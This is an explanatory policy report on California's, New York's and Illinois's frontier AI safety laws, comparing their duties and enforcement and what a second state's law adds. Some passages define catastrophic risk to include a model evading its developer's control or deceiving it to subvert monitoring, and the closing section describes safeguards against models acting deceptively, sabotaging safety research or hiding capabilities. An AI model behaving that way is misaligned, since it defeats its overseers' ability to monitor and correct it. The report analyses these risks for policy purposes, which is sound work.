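# When a second jurisdiction's frontier AI safety law adds real protection

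## The state frontier AI laws and what a second one could add

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Three American states have passed such laws, but Congress has not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The three statutes share most of their wording and target the same few companies.

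A San Francisco developer that already publishes a safety framework under California law can largely reuse it when New York begins requiring one in January. *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky's December 2025 report for the news site Transformer, describes Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal to replace the state's entire bill with California's text. Lapowsky judged the replacement "largely redundant" because large developers already owed those duties in California, though it would give New York's attorney general the power to punish violators. One source saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and a veto.

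In this report, the first law is the one that already binds a developer, and a second law is any later law from another jurisdiction that binds the same developer on the same subject. Hochul's proposal was close to a verbatim copy, which is a second law that repeats the first one's duties and changes only who receives reports and who enforces. New York ended up with a law slightly different from a verbatim copy, and Illinois's law differs more.

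### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on the same class of models, and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations appeared in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 was meant to put those recommendations into law. Analysts for the California State Assembly described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. The bill passed 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 on the Senate's final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

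The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers.

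Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law covers such an incident only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evades the control of its developer or user.

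SB 53 centres on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The company must write, publish and comply with the framework. The statute lists ten topics for it to cover, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its handling of risk from models it uses only internally, and its protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model). SB 53 leaves the substance to the company. No official approves the thresholds or can order the company to improve them.

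The penalty clause makes the framework enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. An awkward side effect is that a company that makes detailed promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises. A developer can also loosen its promises if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

Any frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements with the "system cards" that leading companies already publish.

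Other duties produce information that the public doesn't see. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. Only one category requires no injury: a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would therefore not have to report the theft to California.

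Large developers also send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California exempts these summaries and the incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on incidents.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power to act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover attorney's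 fees.

SB 53's penalties reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must file transparency reports and incident reports, but faces no civil penalty under the law if it files neither. New York and Illinois copied that gap along with the rest.

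SB 53 does not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in the company's own tests, unless the company has promised in its framework not to. The law also does not require an independent audit.

### How New York and Illinois followed

The RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records its main difference from SB 53, a ban on deployments that pose risks of critical harm. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original also required a yearly independent audit, protected contractors as well as employees from retaliation, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in aggregate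 on computing, with no revenue test. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lapowsky reported that this provision was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it in the next session, and Hochul signed this one on those terms on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the article that the original had created with a new one, largely in California's words. The new article dropped the deployment ban, the audit, the whistleblower section, the distillation clause and the spending test.

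The rewrite also strengthened the bill in some ways. It lowered the threshold for critical harm from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, the same as California's, and added the transparency report and the regular summaries of internal-use risk. New York kept or added some terms of its own: a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, higher penalties for repeat violations, a disclosure statement that large developers must file before operating in the state, and a new office to receive the reports and write rules. The final law is stricter than Hochul's December draft, which according to Lapowsky capped fines at $1 million, but much weaker than the bill that legislators had passed.

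The incident trigger changed as well. Lapowsky reported that the original would have required developers to report once they had "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm, whereas the California wording required disclosure only after harm had occurred. This description of the California wording is accurate for stolen weights and loss of control, but the category for deceptive models doesn't require harm.

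Illinois started from the same text as New York but went further. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), a House bill, was a near copy of SB 53 that used the same title and proposed an "ILCompute" to match California's planned public computing cluster. That bill went to the Rules Committee in February 2026, and SB 315 became law instead when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law on the same core template and its annual independent audit as the most notable addition. SB 315 also keeps the whistleblower protections that New York dropped.

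The statutes compare as follows on the points that matter most for a developer's obligations.

| Law | Who it covers | Deadline for incident reports | Who enforces | Maximum civil penalty | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Attorney general only | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
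| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; some academic exemptions | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk | Attorney general; a state office can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
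| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Attorney general; the state emergency agency can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the codified penalty clause, authorizes the attorney general to bring civil actions and rules out private lawsuits. Cooley describes a shift of regulatory oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, but the office within that department has only one narrow penalty of its own. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company owes $1,000 for each day ($365,000 for a full year)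 that it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, plus any unpaid fees.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the rules on incident reporting, disclosure statements and whistleblowers take effect in January 2027, a year before the Act requires developers to have a framework. During 2027, the requirement for large developers to publish frameworks will come from California's and New York's laws.

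None of the three laws accepts compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own, though each lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule if officials designate one. A developer can satisfy the publication duties of all three with a single document on one website, but it must send an incident report separately to each state whose law applies.

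More states may pass frontier AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

### Was California's law itself a second law?

The European Union had rules for many of the same companies before California did. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine model providers for another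 year. In July 2025 the Commission also published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts under Article 56 of the Act, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed; Meta refused. SB 53 was therefore arguably a second law for developers selling in Europe on the day it took effect, but it still made more information public. Under the code, companies send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that would help with systemic risk, while California requires them to publish the framework itself. Some American legislators have treated the two regimes as interchangeable. For example, an Illinois bill separate from SB 315 would have let a developer with a similar safety protocol comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Article 56 safety requirements.

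### Measuring what a second law adds

The European case suggests how to measure. Added protection is the difference between the world with both laws and the world with the first law alone:

added protection = protection under both laws − protection under the first law alone

Supporters of a second law often compare it instead with having no law. When the RAISE Act became law, its Senate sponsor's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), credited it with setting "a new floor for AI safety" by requiring the largest developers to create basic safety protocols. But Newsom had signed SB 53 almost three months earlier, and within two weeks the same developers would have to publish a framework in California, so on this point the RAISE Act required no more than SB 53 did.

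The baseline also includes what companies would do without a law. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks. One effect of the first law was to make this practice mandatory, so that companies could no longer drop it. A second law that imposes the same duty adds less, because companies are already bound by it.

If a developer loses control of a model, someone is injured, and the company recognises at once what has happened, California's law gives it 15 days to tell the state. New York's law requires it to tell New York's office within three days, and that office may pass the report to other governments. The second law can therefore bring the warning forward by up to 12 days. If the model still threatens lives, however, all three laws require a warning within 24 hours, so New York's deadline adds nothing in the most urgent case.

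A second law can also reduce protection. In the first days of an incident, a company's safety staff may have to prepare filings for three states while they are trying to contain the problem. Most companies of this size can afford the lawyers, so the direct cost is probably small. The harm could be greater if overlapping state laws persuaded Congress to override them all.

A second law can add protection by five routes, and they don't depend on the same facts.

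The most obvious thing a second law could add is coverage of companies or people that the first one misses. New York's original spending test would have added developers that had built a powerful model before earning much from it, but the amended law uses California's thresholds and brings in hardly anyone new. Whether a second law benefits more people depends largely on the type of obligation. Publishing a framework is a company-wide duty, so a reader in Albany benefits from California's law as much as one in Los Angeles. Data privacy laws mostly create rights that only a state's own residents can claim, so a copy in another state gives rights to people who lacked them. Lapowsky drew this contrast to explain why copying SB 53 differs from copying a privacy law.

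Even a verbatim copy of California's SB 53 could add protection by letting a second attorney general with jurisdiction over the same conduct enforce the same rules. Only California's attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53, and he or she may lack the staff or evidence for a case, or may not want to sue one of the state's largest employers. The added protection depends on how often the second attorney general would act when the first had not, which is less often than the second would act overall.

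Stricter terms are easier to identify because they are in the text: New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, Illinois's audit requirement, and the $3 million ceiling for repeat violations in both later laws. Where a second law is stricter, it has the same effect as a first law on that point. It is unclear whether these additions change what large companies do or only restate their existing practice.

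A second law may also serve as a fallback. If California's legislature repealed SB 53 or a court struck it down, a New York law that had previously added nothing would then provide the protection on its own. This works only if the same event doesn't disable both laws. A federal statute that preempted (overrode) state frontier AI rules would do so, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

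The last way a second law could add protection is by prompting Congress to act. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker also complained of federal inaction when he signed SB 315, saying that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". If matching state laws lead Congress to adopt their terms as a national floor, which states could exceed, even a redundant copy will have helped people in every state. If they lead Congress to set a ceiling that removes stricter state rules, New York and Illinois will lose the terms in which they went beyond California.

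## Whether the first law already protects people elsewhere

A second law can protect more people only if the first leaves someone out. Lapowsky's contrast with privacy laws implies that California's SB 53 leaves out almost nobody, because it binds the companies themselves.

The wording of SB 53 strengthens this argument. Under the law's central duties, a New Yorker and a Californian are in the same position. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention where the victims live or where the damaged property is, so a developer's framework has to address a pathogen released in Buffalo on the same terms as one released in Fresno. The company also sells the same model in both places. Californians have no private claim that New Yorkers lack, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

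The argument is weaker for the duties that involve a state's own officials or a company's own staff.

### Which duties already reach other states

The clearest company-wide duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is that a large frontier developer must publish a framework for its frontier models, with no exception for models it sells or uses outside the state. A company must also publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, wherever that party is. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk has no territorial limit either, so a false safety claim at a conference in Chicago could breach California law. For people who read a developer's safety commitments, or who depend on the company to keep them, a verbatim copy of the law in a second jurisdiction adds only a second official who can sue.

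*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the two laws' transparency requirements as identical. Lawyers who advise the companies seem to agree. Morrison Foerster's client alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers review and update the framework and transparency materials they prepared for California or New York, but for incident reports it recommends building or updating a process that can meet Illinois's deadlines.

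Incident reports are harder to classify. A developer must report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services, wherever the incident happens, so the office would learn of a loss of control that injured people in Rochester. Whether New York would learn of it depends largely on California. The office or the attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. The report is also exempt from California's public records law, so New York's officials could not get it with a records request. With only California's law in force, they might learn of the incident from the federal government, the news or a company that chose to tell them.

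SB 53's 24-hour warning may already cover the most urgent cases. The developer must warn an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which can be any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If the danger is in Rochester, that agency is presumably in New York, but the company chooses the agency and might pick one in California. New York's law removes some of this uncertainty. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer that has already alerted the police must still report to the state's new office within 72 hours.

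That office, which Phillips-Robins and Singer identify as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, also has more freedom to share what it learns. The amended Act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets it send incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. It could warn Ohio or Texas about an incident that California seems able to share only with its own government and the federal one, so the second law could help people in states that have no frontier law. Illinois's list of permitted recipients is instead close to California's.

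New York's law makes a bigger difference to the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention these summaries, while New York's office will receive its own summaries and may share them. How much protection this adds depends on whether officials can interpret what they receive. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither law provides a framework for analysing incident reports or reports on internal deployment.

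Whistleblower protection comes closest to a right tied to residence, although it depends on where a person works, not where they live. The three states protect employees as follows.

| State | Whom the law covers | Whom they can tell | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general; federal authorities; superiors, or colleagues in the same kind of job with power to act | The employee can sue, recover attorney's fees and ask a court to stop the retaliation |
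| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors in any industry | Supervisors and public bodies | The employee can sue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same employees as in California | The same people as in California, plus the state emergency agency | None in the Act; the employee must rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act |

It is unclear whether SB 53 protects a safety researcher in the Manhattan office of a San Francisco company. The researcher could argue that it does, because the statute defines a covered employee by job and requires the company to tell all such employees about their rights, for example by a notice in "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer". But the protections are in California's Labor Code, and California courts presume that the state's statutes do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature has made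 clear that they do. SB 53 also doesn't list other states' regulators among the people an employee can safely tell, so an engineer in San Francisco who wrote to New York's new office would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's legislators dropped the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act. Phillips-Robins and Singer think this was probably because the state's existing protections may already apply. Since 2022 New York's labour law has protected workers who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This covers more people than SB 53 does. From January a large developer that ignores its own framework will be breaking the RAISE Act, so an employee in Manhattan who reports it will be reporting a breach of New York law and won't have to show that the lapse was dangerous. New York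 has no equivalent of SB 53's anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, although a company could open its California channel to staff in other states.

Illinois copied California's ban on retaliation against employees who make protected reports, but not the means of enforcing it. A Californian employee who sues has to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text of SB 315 sets no civil penalty for retaliation and rules out private lawsuits under the Act. The clause that exempts employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law also cites the wrong section. Illinois employees do gain the right to a workplace notice and an internal reporting channel.

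### Developers that California might not reach

Company-wide duties protect people elsewhere only if California can impose them on the company, and the three statutes define their reach differently.

SB 53 has no territorial clause. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", without specifying where. Other Californian AI laws are more explicit, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). SB 1001 applies to communications with "persons in California", and SB 942 to systems "publicly accessible in California" that have more than a million monthly users. The law firm Baker Botts predicts in *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) that the state will apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products there, as it applies other laws to businesses with sufficient contacts with California.

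New York's Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Illinois's SB 315 uses similar words only in its rule that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it builds, releases or runs a model "in whole or in part in this State". The rest of SB 315, like SB 53, has no general territorial limit.

It's hard to find a developer that falls under New York's law but not California's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and a competitor based elsewhere would have to turn away customers in the most populous state to avoid doing business there. A company that doesn't sell its model is a more plausible exception. California's SB 53 applies from the start of training and requires frameworks to address internal use, so a New York trading firm that trained a general-purpose model of this size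 for its own staff would be a frontier developer. If the firm trained and used the model only in New York and had no business in California, New York would have a strong claim to regulate it and California only a weak one. But a firm with $500 million in revenue probably has some business in California, and no developer of this kind is publicly known.

Some foreign companies release model weights for anyone to download. New York's word "operating" seems to cover such a model when somebody else runs it on a server in Manhattan, even if the developer has never had a customer there. California could argue that the developer "deployed" the model when a Californian downloaded it. Both states put the duty on the developer, but a court would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Hangzhou with no American assets.

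MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's explicit limit could protect the Act from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade. California's SB 53 looks more exposed, because a challenger could argue that it regulates how a Seattle company trains a model in Iowa. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it ruled on pork producers' challenge to California's ban on selling meat from closely confined pigs, most of which are raised in other states. According to *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* in the *Texas Law Review*, the justices unanimously rejected a broad reading of the doctrine's limit on laws with effects outside the state. California can therefore probably hold a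 company that does business there to one standard for all its frontier models.

The disclosure statements add a little protection for people in every state. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed one. California keeps no such list, so if a company publishes no framework, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

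### What later breach notification laws added

Other states have copied a Californian disclosure duty before. In 2003 California became the first state to make companies tell people when someone had obtained their personal data without authorisation. The last two states to follow, Alabama and South Dakota, did so in 2018. On paper, California's law required notice only to California residents.

In 2004 ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta that sold files on consumers to businesses and government agencies, discovered that criminals posing as legitimate customers had bought people's records. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only victims whom a state law entitled to a letter. After news of the letters spread, attorneys general in other states demanded the same for their residents, and ChoicePoint wrote to about 110,000 more people. The Federal Trade Commission,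 which obtained a $10 million civil penalty from the company in 2006, put the number of people affected at more than 163,000.

ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians of its data breach, as California law required, although about three-quarters of the people it eventually wrote to lived in other states. It notified the rest because the California letters had made the breach public, which let officials in other states put pressure on the company. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so an attorney general in Ohio would not know that there was anything to demand. A second law that requires direct notice to officials should therefore add more protection than it would if California published the reports.

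Most states had passed breach notification laws by the end of 2006, and by then a national company that notified only some victims of a breach could expect the same treatment as ChoicePoint. For customers of such companies, a law passed in 2010 or 2018 mainly made an existing practice mandatory. It did more for the patients of a hospital, or the members of a credit union, that served a single state and had never had to follow California's law. Almost no frontier AI developer serves only one state. Some later laws were also stricter than California's. New York's 2005 law required companies to report breaches to the attorney general as well as to victims, and California didn't add that requirement until 2012.

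*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. States adopted the laws at different times, so the study used Federal Trade Commission data for 2002 to 2009 to compare the change in identity theft reports in states that had just passed a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. The security writer Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the researchers' earlier estimate, on data for 2002 to 2007, was only 2 per cent.

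This comparison comes close to measuring what a second law adds. If a company writes to victims in every state because a few states require it, people in states without a law benefit too, and the comparison excludes that shared benefit. The estimate is therefore probably lower than the combined effect of all the laws and closer to what one more state gained by passing its own. A gain of 6 per cent suggests that voluntary notice hadn't reached everyone, although stricter terms in later laws may explain part of the gain.

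The estimate is also uncertain. The Commission's data consist of complaints, and many victims never complain or don't know how the thief got their details. Notification letters may lead more victims to discover a theft and complain, which would hide some of the law's benefit. States that passed laws early may have differed from other states in ways that affected identity theft. Data breaches accounted for at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts, so even a substantial effect on thefts from breaches would be hard to see in the totals. More than a decade later, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) described the effectiveness of these laws as "far from settled".

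A data breach notice lets people protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit when a thief has their Social Security number. But a New Yorker who learned that a developer had lost control of a frontier model could do very little, so any benefit from a second incident-reporting law has to come through officials who know what to do with the report.

### When a company applies one state's rule everywhere

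New Yorkers benefit from SB 53's framework duty because the statute requires the same conduct for all of a developer's frontier models. They benefit from its incident reports or whistleblower channel only if the company does more than California clearly requires. Scholars call this voluntary extension the California effect, in which a business follows the rule of its strictest jurisdiction everywhere it operates.

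The standard example is California's car emission rules of the 1970s, which the Bipartisan Policy Center's *The California Effect Seen Through Children's Online Privacy* cites as the most notable precedent for the state's influence beyond its borders. For years, though, carmakers sold "California cars" in that state and "49-state cars" in the others. Federal law allows other states to adopt California's emission standards, and many did, so some of the influence that people credit to the first law came from these second laws.

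Frankenreiter (2022) studied how American online services changed their privacy policies in response to European privacy law and found much less effect outside Europe than the literature had led people to expect. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter writes that the effect depends mainly on what it costs a business to treat consumers in different places differently, and that most earlier claims about it were based on little more than anecdotes. A website can estimate a visitor's location from a network address and show a deletion button only to Europeans, which costs far less than building two versions of a car engine.

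By this measure, incident reports are the protection developers are least likely to extend to other states voluntarily. Not reporting to New York's officials saves a developer effort and spares it questions it would rather not answer, so New York needs a law if it wants these reports.

A company could restrict its anonymous whistleblower channel to staff in California, but most developers will probably open it to everyone, because safety teams often work across several offices and a single system is simpler to run. Until their own state requires such a channel, employees elsewhere would rely on a company policy that management could withdraw.

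## What a second enforcer adds

From 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, as California's attorney general already can. The developer's duty stays the same, so on this point New York adds protection mainly in cases that California does not pursue.

### How a second enforcer changes the odds

Suppose a developer breaks a rule that both laws contain. Let p be the probability that the first enforcer acts on the violation, and q the probability that the second acts when the first has not. The chance that at least one of them acts is p + (1 − p)q, so the second enforcer contributes:

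gain = (1 − p) × q

If California acts on 30 per cent of violations and New York acts on 30 per cent of those that California leaves alone, the chance that at least one state acts on a violation rises by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, from 0.30 to 0.51. If the same obstacles stop both offices, New York will act on a smaller share of the violations California leaves alone. If that share is 10 per cent, the chance rises only to 0.37.

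The first enforcer may also change its behaviour. California's attorney general, who has many other cases, might leave some of the AI work to New York. If p slips to 0.25 while q stays at 0.1, the total is 0.325, and New York's law has added two and a half percentage points. If p fell below about 0.22, the two offices together would do less than California did alone. Rivalry could instead lead California to enforce more, since attorneys general often run for higher office and few would want a counterpart to win a case against a company from their own state.

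| Illustrative case | p | q | Chance that somebody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First law alone | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |
| Second enforcer acts independently | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Same obstacles stop both | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Same obstacles, and the first relaxes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Same obstacles, but rivalry spurs the first | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.415 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has a record of SB 53 cases from which to estimate the real ones.

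The second office's total caseload can overstate q, because some of its cases may duplicate the first office's. Suppose California and New York each pursue 30 of 100 violations. If California has already taken 23 of New York's cases, New York adds only 7 of the 70 violations that California left, which is the q = 0.1 case.

The simple formula also overstates the gain because New York's attorney general can already investigate AI companies without a frontier law. On 12 June, Letitia James served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). New York's frontier law had not yet taken effect, and most of the coalition had no such law. The second law should get credit only for the extra cases it makes possible. Suppose California misses 70 per cent of violations. If James would have acted on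 10 per cent of those under her existing powers, and the new law raises that to 30 per cent, the gain is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, a third less than the 0.21 the simple formula gives.

### Why two enforcers might fail together

Political scientists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether overlapping offices waste money. Martin Landau's 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* is the classic defence of overlap. Landau pointed out that engineers duplicate parts on purpose, and that a car with two brake circuits is safer than a car with one, even if neither circuit is perfect. This holds only if the circuits fail independently, because if both depend on one hose, a burst hose disables both.

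Legal scholar Robert Cover applied a similar idea to American courts in *The Uses of Jurisdictional Redundancy* (1981). State and federal courts often have power over the same dispute, and Cover thought this overlap was useful for more than catching honest mistakes. Officials in one place may have a personal or political interest in the outcome, or share an outlook that blinds them to some kinds of wrong. A second court with different interests and a different outlook can correct for that. It can also try a new rule while the first keeps the old one.

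Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) is more sceptical. It presents a formal model in which agencies choose how much effort to put into a shared task. Each agency benefits if another does the work, so adding agencies can lead them all to do less. In the model, duplication helps most when the agencies' preferences are far from those of the politicians who direct them, and least when one agency is already keen to do the task. For frontier AI, this means a second enforcer matters more if California's attorney general is reluctant to enforce the law than if he is eager.

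The three states with frontier laws differ less than Cover would want. All three attorneys general are Democrats from large states that have chosen to regulate AI. A change in political fashion, or a party leadership friendlier to the industry, could affect all of them at once. The enforcers who are politically independent of these three are in states without such a law.

New York has weaker ties to the industry than California. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California's budget depends heavily on income tax from technology workers. But close ties can also give an enforcer leverage. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office helped oversee OpenAI's corporate restructuring and that the state has told the company it has an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its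 products. New York has no comparable relationship with OpenAI.

The two states' enforcers also have separate budgets and staff. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Bonta planned in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", and he has since described a dedicated AI oversight programme. If a budget cut ended that programme, New York's would survive. Their expertise is less separate, because few people know enough about frontier models to judge a developer's safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53's approach as giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic,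 and one of its advisers now works for OpenAI. New York will be recruiting from the same small pool of experts or borrowing California's conclusions.

A second enforcer's usefulness probably depends most on what information it has. Both attorneys general will read the same published frameworks, system cards and newspapers. If a company quietly skips a test it promised in its framework, neither will find out unless an employee comes forward. New York's separate incident reports and risk summaries help because its officials may notice something that California's missed in a similar document. Insurance regulators have long checked each other in roughly this way.

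### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first test of SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

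OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests had indicated, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

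Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the public rankings for completing tasks without help. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

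The dispute therefore depends on how to read a sentence OpenAI wrote, and on a measurement that only OpenAI is well placed to make. A second attorney general would face both problems. If New York's law had been in force, James's lawyers would have had the same framework and safety report, and a New York judge would have had to decide whether the same sentence was ambiguous. James might have read it differently from Bonta, which is the kind of independent judgement Cover valued, but she would have had no better evidence about the model.

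A second reading also has a downside if OpenAI was right. The formula assumes that a violation has occurred, but enforcers sometimes sue over lawful conduct. If each office independently and wrongly pursued 5 per cent of lawful releases, a developer would face an unjustified case over nearly 10 per cent of them. Having to defend a case over an unclear promise would give companies another reason to promise less.

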